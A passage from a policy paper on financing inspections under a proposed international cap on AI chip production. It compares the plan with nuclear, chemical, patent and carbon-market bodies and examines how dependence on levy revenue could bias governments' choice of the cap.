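The draft gives no figure for any of this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects methods partly for being cost-effective, but assesses their costs qualitatively, without a model. Spending on research has been tiny. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant devices that would enforce rules on AI chips, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for similar work.

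The staffing plan below is invented and assumes that each employee costs $200,000 a year, including travel and offices. It places two resident inspectors at each data centre, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at each commercial nuclear power plant.

| Invented plan | Staff | Cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of ten at 50 chip, memory and packaging plants | 500 | 100 |
| Two residents at each of 1,000 data centres | 2,000 | 400 |
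| Registry staff, analysts and challenge inspectors | 500 | 100 |
| Cameras, seals and sensors | – | 150 |
| A trusted data centre for rerunning jobs | – | 150 |
| Research into better methods | – | 100 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The cost of inspection depends most on the number of data centres. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill about 1,000 sites if each held 20,000 chips, but about 20,000 sites if each held 1,000. Two resident inspectors at each of 20,000 sites would cost about $8 billion a year, bringing the cost of the whole inspectorate to $8.7 billion, or nearly $1,100 for every new chip. That is only 5 per cent of the rent in the example, but two-fifths of the $21 billion that is the lowest earlier estimate of what a levy could actually collect in its first year. The draft would let the technical body require states to move their chips into fewer facilities, and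 the saving on inspectors is a good reason to use that power early.

Searching for undeclared chips could also become expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the world total to specific facilities. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As dangerous AI systems come to need fewer chips, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

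Meters built into chips could eventually replace many of the resident inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people for at least its first five years.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections cost

The UN's nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026 and total resources of €759 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. Much of this pays for work other than inspection, such as nuclear safety and medicine. The IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* puts the part for verification at about €172 million, counting a dollar as a euro. With this money and some voluntary contributions, the agency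 watches more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The €172 million comes to roughly €250,000 per facility.

A $1 billion chip inspectorate would have about five times as much. It might need the money, because nuclear inspectors visit most sites only occasionally. Factories should be the easier part of the job. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each type of equipment controlled by nuclear suppliers has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

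The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can operate on less than €100 million a year because it samples the chemical industry instead of monitoring it continuously. It planned 210 industry inspections for 2026. Sampling would work poorly for a chip treaty if a few months of secret training could produce a dangerous AI system.

### Relying on contributions from states

Both organisations depend on assessed contributions. The United Nations bases its scale on national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted countries and a ceiling of 22 per cent, which the United States pays. China now pays about 20 per cent. Contributions under the chemical weapons treaty follow the same scale, adjusted because a few UN members have not joined the treaty (OPCW 2025). The IAEA calculates contributions for verification separately, so that its poorer members can pay a smaller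 share.

A scale of contributions sets what each state owes, but states may still not pay. When the IAEA's members reviewed the accounts for 2025, the EU complained that €124.2 million of regular contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of the year's total. It called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented and warned of a serious risk that the agency would run short of cash.

The United Nations is in deeper financial trouble. By 1 December 2025 its members owed $877 million for that year and another $709 million from earlier years, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The United States owed most of it. The $1.586 billion total was almost half of the $3.45 billion budget the General Assembly approved for 2026 (UN News, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025). That budget abolished 2,900 posts. In January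 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July.

The UN's penalty for late payment is weak. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes as much as two full years of contributions, so a large payer can stay more than a year behind without consequences. UN rules also normally return unspent money to members as a credit, even if the UN couldn't spend it only because other members had not paid.

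Even when states pay their dues on time, they can shrink an inspectorate's real budget by insisting on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget the same in cash while prices rise. With inflation at 3 per cent, a frozen budget buys 14 per cent less after five years. Both the IAEA and the OPCW planned their 2026 budgets on this basis. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the OPCW's members, India welcomed the restraint but also asked for a return to 241 industry inspections a year, the usual number before the pandemic. The frozen budget may not be the only reason inspections fell to 210, but members evidently want both low contributions and frequent inspections.

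Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would pay for a chip inspectorate at first, which would concentrate these risks. If they split the cost evenly, either could halve the budget by not paying. Each would also have to approve money for people whose main job was to inspect its own data centres.

### Bodies that live on fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, hardly needs contributions from governments, which provide only a few per cent of its income. About three-quarters comes from international patent applications, for which the basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs. Applicants must pay to get the service, so WIPO has little trouble with arrears. It has run surpluses for years and built up large reserves.

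WIPO's income rises with the number of patent applications, and critics have long complained that this makes it too friendly to patent holders. The damage is limited because WIPO only processes applications, while national patent offices decide whether to grant patents. A chip inspectorate would have more power over the activity that paid for it.

The UN board that issued carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol also decided whether projects qualified for them. It took some credits for the Adaptation Fund and covered its own costs by charging 10 cents each for the first 15,000 credits a project received in a year and 20 cents for each credit after that. The board therefore earned money from every credit it approved, including credits that rewarded factories for making more waste gas.

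Projects also hired and paid the auditors who checked their claims. The board suspended two of the largest auditing firms, DNV in 2008 and SGS in 2009, because their checks were not good enough. The board could discipline auditors, but projects still chose and paid them.

When the price of credits fell below a euro, the 20-cent fee was a large part of a credit's value, and many project owners stopped asking for credits. Companies registered more than 3,000 projects in 2012, partly to meet a European deadline, but only a few hundred in 2013. The board survived by cutting its costs and spending the surplus it had saved during the boom. In 2021 it still had enough for governments to move $30 million to the body that replaced it.

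A chip inspection fee would be less exposed to a fall in chip prices than payments to states, which depend on the rent. If the cap stopped binding and the rent vanished, a $125 fee would add only about 0.4 per cent to the price of a $31,000 chip. Buyers would hardly notice, and inspections could continue.

### An inspector that earns more when factories make more

Suppose the treaty gives the inspectorate $125 for every chip. If states tighten the cap from 8 million chips to 4 million, the inspectorate loses half its income but has just as many factories and data centres to watch. Its director would have a reason to advise against tightening. If a plant that inspectors could not track made 2 million chips a year, halting it would also cost the inspectorate $250 million, a quarter of its income under the 8 million cap.

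Giving the inspectorate a share of the rent instead would not solve the problem. In the competitive example, the rent is highest at a cap of 6 million chips, so the inspectorate would receive the most money at that cap, regardless of which cap was safest.

| Chips allowed a year | Income from $125 a chip ($ billion) | Income from 0.625% of the rent ($ billion) | Fee that raises a fixed $1 billion |
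|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | $125 |
| 6 million | 0.75 | 1.13 | $167 |
| 4 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | $250 |
| 2 million | 0.25 | 0.63 | $500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none possible |

A fixed budget, shown in the last column, removes the incentive. States set the inspection budget, and the fee per chip is that budget divided by expected output. Even at 2 million chips, the $500 fee is only 1 per cent of the rent on each chip. Any surplus should go to the general fund or reduce the next year's fee, so that the inspectorate gains nothing when output exceeds the forecast.

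American drug regulation already works much like this. Congress sets the total to be raised in fees, and the Food and Drug Administration works out what each company owes from the expected number of applications and products. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) treat those fees, and the charges that fund the American board overseeing company auditors, as models for funding checks on AI systems. They want to separate the company that pays from the organisation that evaluates it. At present AI developers often choose and pay their own evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues describe developers limiting what evaluators may see and giving them very little time.

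A fee per chip gives inspectors a useful incentive to find hidden chips, because they earn more when they do. If hidden output equalled 5 per cent of the cap, charging the fee on it would raise $50 million. But a state accused of cheating could say that the inspectors were paid to find it guilty. It seems better to give up this incentive and judge inspectors by whether outside reviewers can reproduce their findings.

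### Paying for inspections when production stops

A levy on new chips could not fund an inspectorate if states halted production altogether, but the inspectorate would still have most of its work to do. Inspectors would have to confirm that factories stayed idle and that data centres used their existing chips lawfully, when hidden chips would be worth more than ever.

A reserve would cover a short halt. The inspectorate could save $2 billion, enough for two years' spending, by charging an extra $50 a chip for five years. This would bring the total fee in those years to $175 a chip, still less than 1 per cent of the rent. An outside custodian should hold the reserve, and the treaty should stop members from taking it back when they are short of money.

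For a longer halt, the inspectorate could charge the owners of existing chips. A yearly fee of $50 on each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips now in use would raise about $1 billion. Income would depend on the number of chips inspectors have to watch, which reflects their workload better than the number made that year. At first, though, only the owners of chips that inspectors had found would pay. If those were the 15.7 million chips that Epoch traced to particular companies, the fee would have to be about $64 per chip to raise the same amount.

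### Keeping the collectors from controlling the inspectors

Any levy collected at the factory would pass through very few governments. If Taiwan or the United States collected the money and forwarded it once a year, that government could delay payment whenever inspectors found something embarrassing. The UN already has this problem with late payments from its members, but the inspection body would have fewer payers and more would be at stake.

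The inspectorate should therefore have first claim on the levy. In the example, the first $1 billion collected each year would go to inspections, and states would share the other $159 billion. A state that withheld the levy would then be taking money from every recipient as well as from the inspectors. If revenue fell, the states' shares would shrink first, and inspections would lose money only if the levy raised less than $1 billion.

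Keeping the money out of national budgets would be safer still. The inspectorate's fund could bill chip makers directly, as the oil spill funds bill importers. Under the draft, no chip may move without the technical body's approval, so the body could refuse approval until the maker had paid. This would give it the same leverage over chip makers that WIPO has over patent applicants. Each year's levy should pay for the next year's inspections, so that the inspectorate would have twelve months' warning if there were a dispute over money.

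States would still have to approve the fixed budget, and a consensus rule would let either the United States or China block it. The treaty could set the budget for five years, with automatic increases for inflation and for the number of declared sites. If members could not agree on the next budget, the old one would continue with the same increases. An independent auditor would need to check the spending, because an organisation with guaranteed money and few rivals can easily become wasteful.

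Assessed contributions make sense as a backstop, which states would pay only if the reserve fell below one year's spending. They should come from all members, not just two. If the United States refused to pay its share under the UN's scale, a $1 billion budget would be short by $220 million, which the other members could cover by paying 28 per cent more. No funding arrangement would save the inspectorate if a major producing state closed its factories to inspectors, but this one would prevent that state from quietly disabling the inspectorate by not paying.

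## How dependence on the revenue could distort the cap

An inspectorate with a fixed budget gains nothing when states change the cap. But the governments that set the cap would share the other $159 billion, so they would still have a financial interest in how many chips companies make. A finance ministry that has built the money into its spending plans may favour the cap that raises the most revenue, whether or not it is the safest.

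### The cap that raises the most money

In the competitive example, the scarcity rent on each chip is 60 − 5Q thousand dollars, where Q is the cap in millions of chips. The total rent, in billions of dollars, is therefore

R = (60 − 5Q) × Q

Raising the cap gives the government more chips to tax but lowers the rent on each one. The two effects balance when 60 − 10Q = 0, where Q is the cap in millions of chips. Revenue therefore peaks at $180 billion a year, with a cap of 6 million chips.

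| Cap (million chips) | Rent on each chip | Total rent ($ billion) | Change if states allow 1 million more ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50,000 | 100 | +35 |
| 4 | $40,000 | 160 | +15 |
| 6 | $30,000 | 180 | −5 |
| 8 | $20,000 | 160 | −25 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 100 | −45 |

Caps of 4 million and 8 million chips both yield $160 billion, but a treasury seeking more revenue would want to raise the first and lower the second. Changing either cap by a million chips in that direction would bring in another $15 billion.

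A treasury's temptation to push for a cap of 6 million makes AI more dangerous only if the safe cap is lower than that, and the temptation grows as the cap tightens. If the safe cap is 8 million, pushing for 6 million makes the cap stricter than necessary. That would raise another $20 billion in revenue but cost chip buyers another $70 billion.

The earlier estimates for Nvidia's sales suggest that treasuries would at first want a tighter cap. Cutting output by 50 per cent instead of 30 per cent increased the rent at all three elasticities. Treasuries would probably be tempted to loosen the cap only if it were severe, which is the kind of cap that people most worried about AI would want.

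The cap that raises the most revenue also depends on competition between chip makers. A single seller will make fewer chips than the cap allows if the levy per chip exceeds 60 − 10Q thousand dollars, where Q is the cap in millions of chips. The most the levy can raise is therefore (60 − 10Q) × Q billion dollars, which peaks at $90 billion with a cap of 3 million chips. With two equal rivals, the peak is $120 billion at 4 million chips. So at a cap of 4 million, a treasury that taxes many makers could raise more revenue if the cap were higher, while one that taxes a single seller could raise more if it were lower.

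A government that cared about its chip buyers as well as its treasury would prefer a looser cap. If a state collected all the rent and had a quarter of the buyers, a cap of about 6.9 million chips would leave it best off financially. If states instead shared the rent in proportion to their purchases, each would be best off with no binding cap.

### Falling demand and a planned end

Suppose demand weakens to 75 − 5Q, as in the earlier example. Revenue falls from $160 billion to $140 billion at a cap of 4 million chips, and to $120 billion at a cap of 8 million. The most a government can now collect is about $151 billion, at a cap of 5.5 million. A government that has promised $160 billion could therefore reduce its shortfall, but not eliminate it, by moving the cap towards 5.5 million.

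The revenue would also give governments a reason to oppose other safety rules. If a ban on some dangerous use of AI weakened demand by the same amount, the treasury would lose $20 billion a year at a cap of 4 million chips, even though companies made just as many.

A cap might be needed only until someone can build advanced AI safely. Revenue would start to fall before the cap ended, because buyers would stop paying for scarcity they expected to disappear. Suppose a chip lasts four years and scarcity adds $5,000 a year to its value, for the total rent of $20,000 at a cap of 8 million chips. A chip bought one year before the cap ends would be scarce for only that year, so its rent would be $5,000. Ignoring interest, total revenue would fall from $160 billion to $120 billion with three years left, $80 billion with two and $40 billion with one. The decline would be slower if factories needed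 years to expand after the cap ended.

A treasury could stop this decline by postponing the end of the cap or refusing to set an end date. Keeping an unnecessary cap would cost chip buyers $200 billion a year, though it would not make AI more dangerous.

### Tobacco and alcohol

In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to make yearly payments with no end date, worth about $206 billion over the first 25 years. The payments fall when cigarette sales fall, so the states have a financial interest in continued smoking. Many states also sold bonds to be repaid from some of the future payments, and several used the money to cover ordinary budget deficits.

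In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, and it warned that doing so might make it miss a payment of more than $2 billion to the states. Dozens of state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, although most of their states had sued the company a few years earlier. The judge reduced it, and the Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

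However, the states did not protect cigarette sales in general. They banned smoking in many workplaces and repeatedly raised cigarette taxes, and the share of American adults who smoke has roughly halved since 1998. Many of the tax increases came after the 2001 recession, when states had budget gaps. Higher taxes raised more money while reducing smoking, so the states' need for revenue supported their health policy. A treasury facing a cap of 8 million chips would be in the same position.

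The end of Prohibition is an example of a government's need for revenue working against a limit. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, giving up most of the tax on it. During the Depression, income tax receipts fell by more than half, and campaigners against the ban promised that alcohol taxes would help replace them. The ban ended in 1933, but widespread lawbreaking had also turned voters against it, so it is hard to say how much the need for revenue mattered.

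### Carbon allowances in the European Union

The European Union's carbon market is a closer parallel because governments sell allowances under a cap. Power plants, factories and other large polluters need one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2022 the EU decided to raise €20 billion from allowances for REPowerEU, its plan to stop relying on Russian fossil fuels.

The European Commission first proposed raising money by selling allowances from a reserve that keeps surplus ones off the market. EU rules would otherwise have cancelled many of the allowances in the reserve, so selling them would have let companies emit more in total. EU governments and the European Parliament chose other sources. According to an opinion article in Observador, *Carbono a preço do ouro, o que significa para Portugal*, 60 per cent of the money was to come from the Innovation Fund, which carbon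 revenue already financed. The other 40 per cent was to come from the early sale of allowances scheduled for auction between 2027 and 2030. The EU's need for money therefore affected the timing of its allowance sales more than the total number it would sell.

The EU set its revenue target in euros, so the number of allowances it had to sell depended on the price. Raising €20 billion takes 267 million allowances at €75 each, but 400 million at €50. A chip treaty that promised a fixed sum from quota sales would have the same flaw, because it would have to allow more chips whenever demand was weak. If the cap was already looser than the one that raised the most money, selling more quotas would reduce revenue.

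Apart from the early sale, the EU's emissions limit has mostly held. Its carbon market raised €43.2 billion in 2025, while the emissions it covers fell by about 2 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind*. More than half of the money went directly to member states.

A formula also limits how many allowances governments can auction. When the surplus is moderately high, the reserve takes in the excess over 833 million allowances. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* reports that the surplus for 2025 was about 1,023 million, so the reserve will take in 190 million in the 12 months from September 2026. At €75 each, those allowances would be worth about €14 billion.

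Governments may lose little revenue by holding back allowances, because scarcity raises the price of those they still sell. In 2025 the average EU allowance price rose by 13 per cent and auction revenue by 11 per cent, although governments sold slightly fewer allowances, according to WAM's *EU carbon markets rose to €777 billion in 2025* (2026). If tightening the cap increases revenue, the EU's record provides little evidence about whether governments would keep a cap that cost them money.

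The formula can also change. In April 2026 the Commission proposed that the reserve should stop cancelling allowances above 400 million, which would keep them available for future use. Even the expectation of new rules can affect revenue. WAM reports that carbon prices fell by 29 per cent over three months in early 2026, partly because expectations about future rules differed.

### South Korea's Future Fund

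Some governments already rely on money from AI chips, even without a cap. In September 2026 South Korea's government forecast total revenue of 880.8 trillion won for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (2026). The government classes about 18 per cent of this, 158.5 trillion won, as windfall revenue, meaning tax above the long-term trend, and attributes it mainly to the chip boom. The windfall is about $120 billion, more than the highest estimate of what a levy could collect worldwide in the first year of a 30 per cent cut.

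South Korea's government plans to put its semiconductor tax windfall into a new Future Fund. The Korea Times' *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (2026) explains that the government will calculate a trend from the average growth of tax revenue over the past ten years. If forecast revenue exceeds the trend, the difference goes into the fund. For example, if the trend is 420 trillion won and the forecast is 560 trillion, the fund receives 140 trillion. If revenue later falls below the trend, the government can withdraw money.

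One weakness of this rule is that a long boom raises the trend. If tax revenue grows by 5 per cent a year for nine years and 40 per cent in the tenth, average growth is 8.5 per cent. On revenue of 500 trillion won, the government could spend 17.5 trillion won more the following year before it had to save anything than if average growth had stayed at 5 per cent.

When officials announced the fund in August, some projections put it at more than 100 trillion won in its first year. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, and the fund should now start with 201.5 trillion won, up from 162.3 trillion in the September proposal, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The extra 39.2 trillion won comes from tax revenue that exceeded official forecasts.

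Politicians began competing for the money before the fund existed. Under the government's proposal, 104.4 trillion won would stay in reserve, 45.4 trillion would pay for projects and 12.5 trillion would reduce borrowing. The opposition called the fund a "slush fund" and wanted to repay debt instead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Budget reaches 825 trillion won after bipartisan deal* reports that the parties agreed to use another 5 trillion won to reduce borrowing and to pay for a 4.1 trillion won budget increase from the fund. Local governments, which normally receive a share of extra tax revenue, had objected to losing it and got another 10.8 trillion won from this year's surplus.

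Saving makes sense because South Korea's tax revenue has been unstable. It exceeded forecasts by 50 to 60 trillion won in both 2021 and 2022, then fell short by 87 trillion over the next two years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But the government can change part of the fund's spending without parliament's approval. The December deal lowered that share from 30 to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026).

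The government also wants to spend some of the windfall on making more chips. The president's chief of staff said it would help expand electricity and water supplies for chip factories, according to The Standard. The 2027 budget proposal creates a special account to increase chip production capacity. If South Korea joined a cap after building these factories, it would have more to lose by leaving them idle, so it would have reason to bargain for a looser cap even before receiving any money from a levy.

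### Taiwan's cash payments

In August 2026 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, announced that the government would use part of its windfall to pay every resident NT$10,000, about $314, in 2027. The payments would cost NT$235.7 billion, or 6 per cent of the central government's projected revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI server boom funds $314 universal cash payout in Taiwan*. Lai said they would require "effectively no new borrowing".

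The opposition Kuomintang then proposed a cash payout of NT$20,000. By the end of October, tax revenue was NT$791 billion above plan for the year, and the party argued that the government should return the money to the people, according to UA.News' *Kuomintang seeks passage of NT$20,000 payout law*. The legislature passed the bill by 50 votes to 46 on 20 November, eight days before local elections. During the debate, a lawmaker from Lai's party complained that supporters of defence, health insurance, long-term care and children's programmes were all claiming the AI dividend, as if it would never run out (蕃新聞, *普發現金2萬特別條例三讀 50票贊成46票反對*, 2026).

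Taiwan's government says the larger, NT$20,000 payment would cost more than NT$470 billion, while its usable surplus is only NT$85.7 billion. 聯合新聞網 reports in *普發現金2萬元特別條例三讀 生效日起三個月內發放完畢* that the law would therefore require heavy borrowing, which it exempts from the usual annual limit. On 4 December the premier refused to countersign the law, which he says the constitution allows. The NT$10,000 payment was still waiting for the legislature to approve the 2027 budget, according to 聯合新聞網's *政院：普發2萬特別條例須舉債且侵害預算權 不予副署*.

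Some politicians want to make such payments routine. The Kuomintang supports a permanent law on when and how the government should pay out surplus revenue. The smaller Taiwan People's Party voted against the NT$20,000 bill but also wants permanent rules, as long as payments don't require borrowing. Taiwan's central bank governor has called a permanent scheme inappropriate, particularly if the government funds it entirely by borrowing.

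Both countries' experience shows how quickly a windfall can attract claims, and Taiwan's legislature was willing to borrow when the surplus was too small for the payment it wanted. No global cap exists, so neither case shows that chip revenue has changed one.

### Letting a separate body set the cap

A treaty could let a technical panel with no responsibility for public spending set the cap. The panel would assess risks without considering revenue, and its budget would be fixed, like the inspectorate's. This would work better if finance ministries had no say in appointing the panel.

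The draft by Scher and colleagues instead gives the decision to its Executive Council, where the United States or China could block a tighter cap to protect its revenue. Members could agree that the panel's recommendation takes effect unless every council member rejects it. A government that wanted more revenue would then have to persuade all the others to overrule the panel.

The treaty could also make it harder to loosen the cap than to tighten it. A three-year delay before any increase would make loosening less attractive to a government facing an election or a budget gap, and would give inspectors time to prepare. Tightening could take effect at once in an emergency. The delay would also postpone safe increases, but chip buyers can recover from a late increase more easily than states can recall chips they should not have allowed.

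### Fixed payments and savings

A fund could pay states amounts that don't depend on the cap. In the example, the rent is at least $100 billion at any cap from 2 million to 10 million chips. If the fund paid out exactly $100 billion a year, no recipient would gain by moving the cap within that range.

If the producing states kept the surplus, which is $60 billion a year at a cap of 4 million, they would still have the same reason to move the cap. An international reserve would be a better place for it. After ten years at that cap, the reserve would hold $600 billion before interest, enough to continue the payments for six years after the cap ended. Governments would then have less reason to delay ending the cap, and the reserve could also cover shortfalls when demand weakened.

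But governments are tempted to draw on a large reserve. Donors to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund agreed in 2026 to draw on its unspent money while cutting their new contributions. South Korea's political parties agreed to use the Future Fund for extra spending before the fund had opened. A chip reserve would need an outside custodian, like the inspectorate's, and a majority of both paying and receiving states should have to approve any early withdrawal.

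A stricter fund would spend only its investment returns, as Norway broadly does with its oil money. A chip fund that saved $160 billion a year and spent 3 per cent of its balance annually could spend only $4.8 billion after the first year and $48 billion after the tenth, ignoring growth. States would hardly depend on the levy, but in the early years they would receive too little to cover what the cap costs them. A fixed payment with a reserve is probably the better compromise.

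### Borrowing against future revenue

The treaty should forbid states from selling their future payments, as American states did with their tobacco settlement money. A state due to receive $5 billion a year for ten years could sell those payments to investors for about $31 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate. If the state then broke the cap and the fund stopped paying, the investors would bear the loss unless the state had guaranteed the payments. The state would already have its money, so the threat of withholding payments would no longer deter it.

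Borrowing can also make governments more committed to a cap. The EU plans to start a second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, in 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU injects €3b for greener buildings, transport ahead of 2028 emissions scheme* reports that the European Investment Bank is making €3 billion available so that governments can finance programmes before carbon revenue arrives. A government that needs the revenue to repay a loan has a reason not to abandon the market, but it also has a reason to care how much the market raises. A chip treaty would need to avoid that second incentive.

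### Paying the money to citizens

Dividends would give voters a reason to defend the cap, and probably a much weaker reason to change its level. Suppose the United States collected all the rent in the example and divided it equally among 340 million people. At a cap of 4 million chips, each person would receive about $470 a year. Raising the cap to 6 million would add only $59, while repealing it would eliminate the dividend. At a cap of 2 million, the dividend would be $294, and raising the cap to 4 million would add $176. A dividend would therefore create more pressure to raise a cap designed to cut chip output very sharply.

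Alaska saves part of its oil income in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982. The dividend depends mainly on past saving and investment returns, so pumping more oil this year hardly changes it. A chip dividend could work the same way, although it would start small unless governments added money from elsewhere.

Alaskans have fiercely defended their oil dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the next governor won election in 2018 after promising to pay residents the missing money. Voters who received a chip dividend might also demand larger payments from a reserve meant for the years after the cap. If they succeeded, the government would again depend on the levy and have a reason to keep the cap after it was no longer needed.
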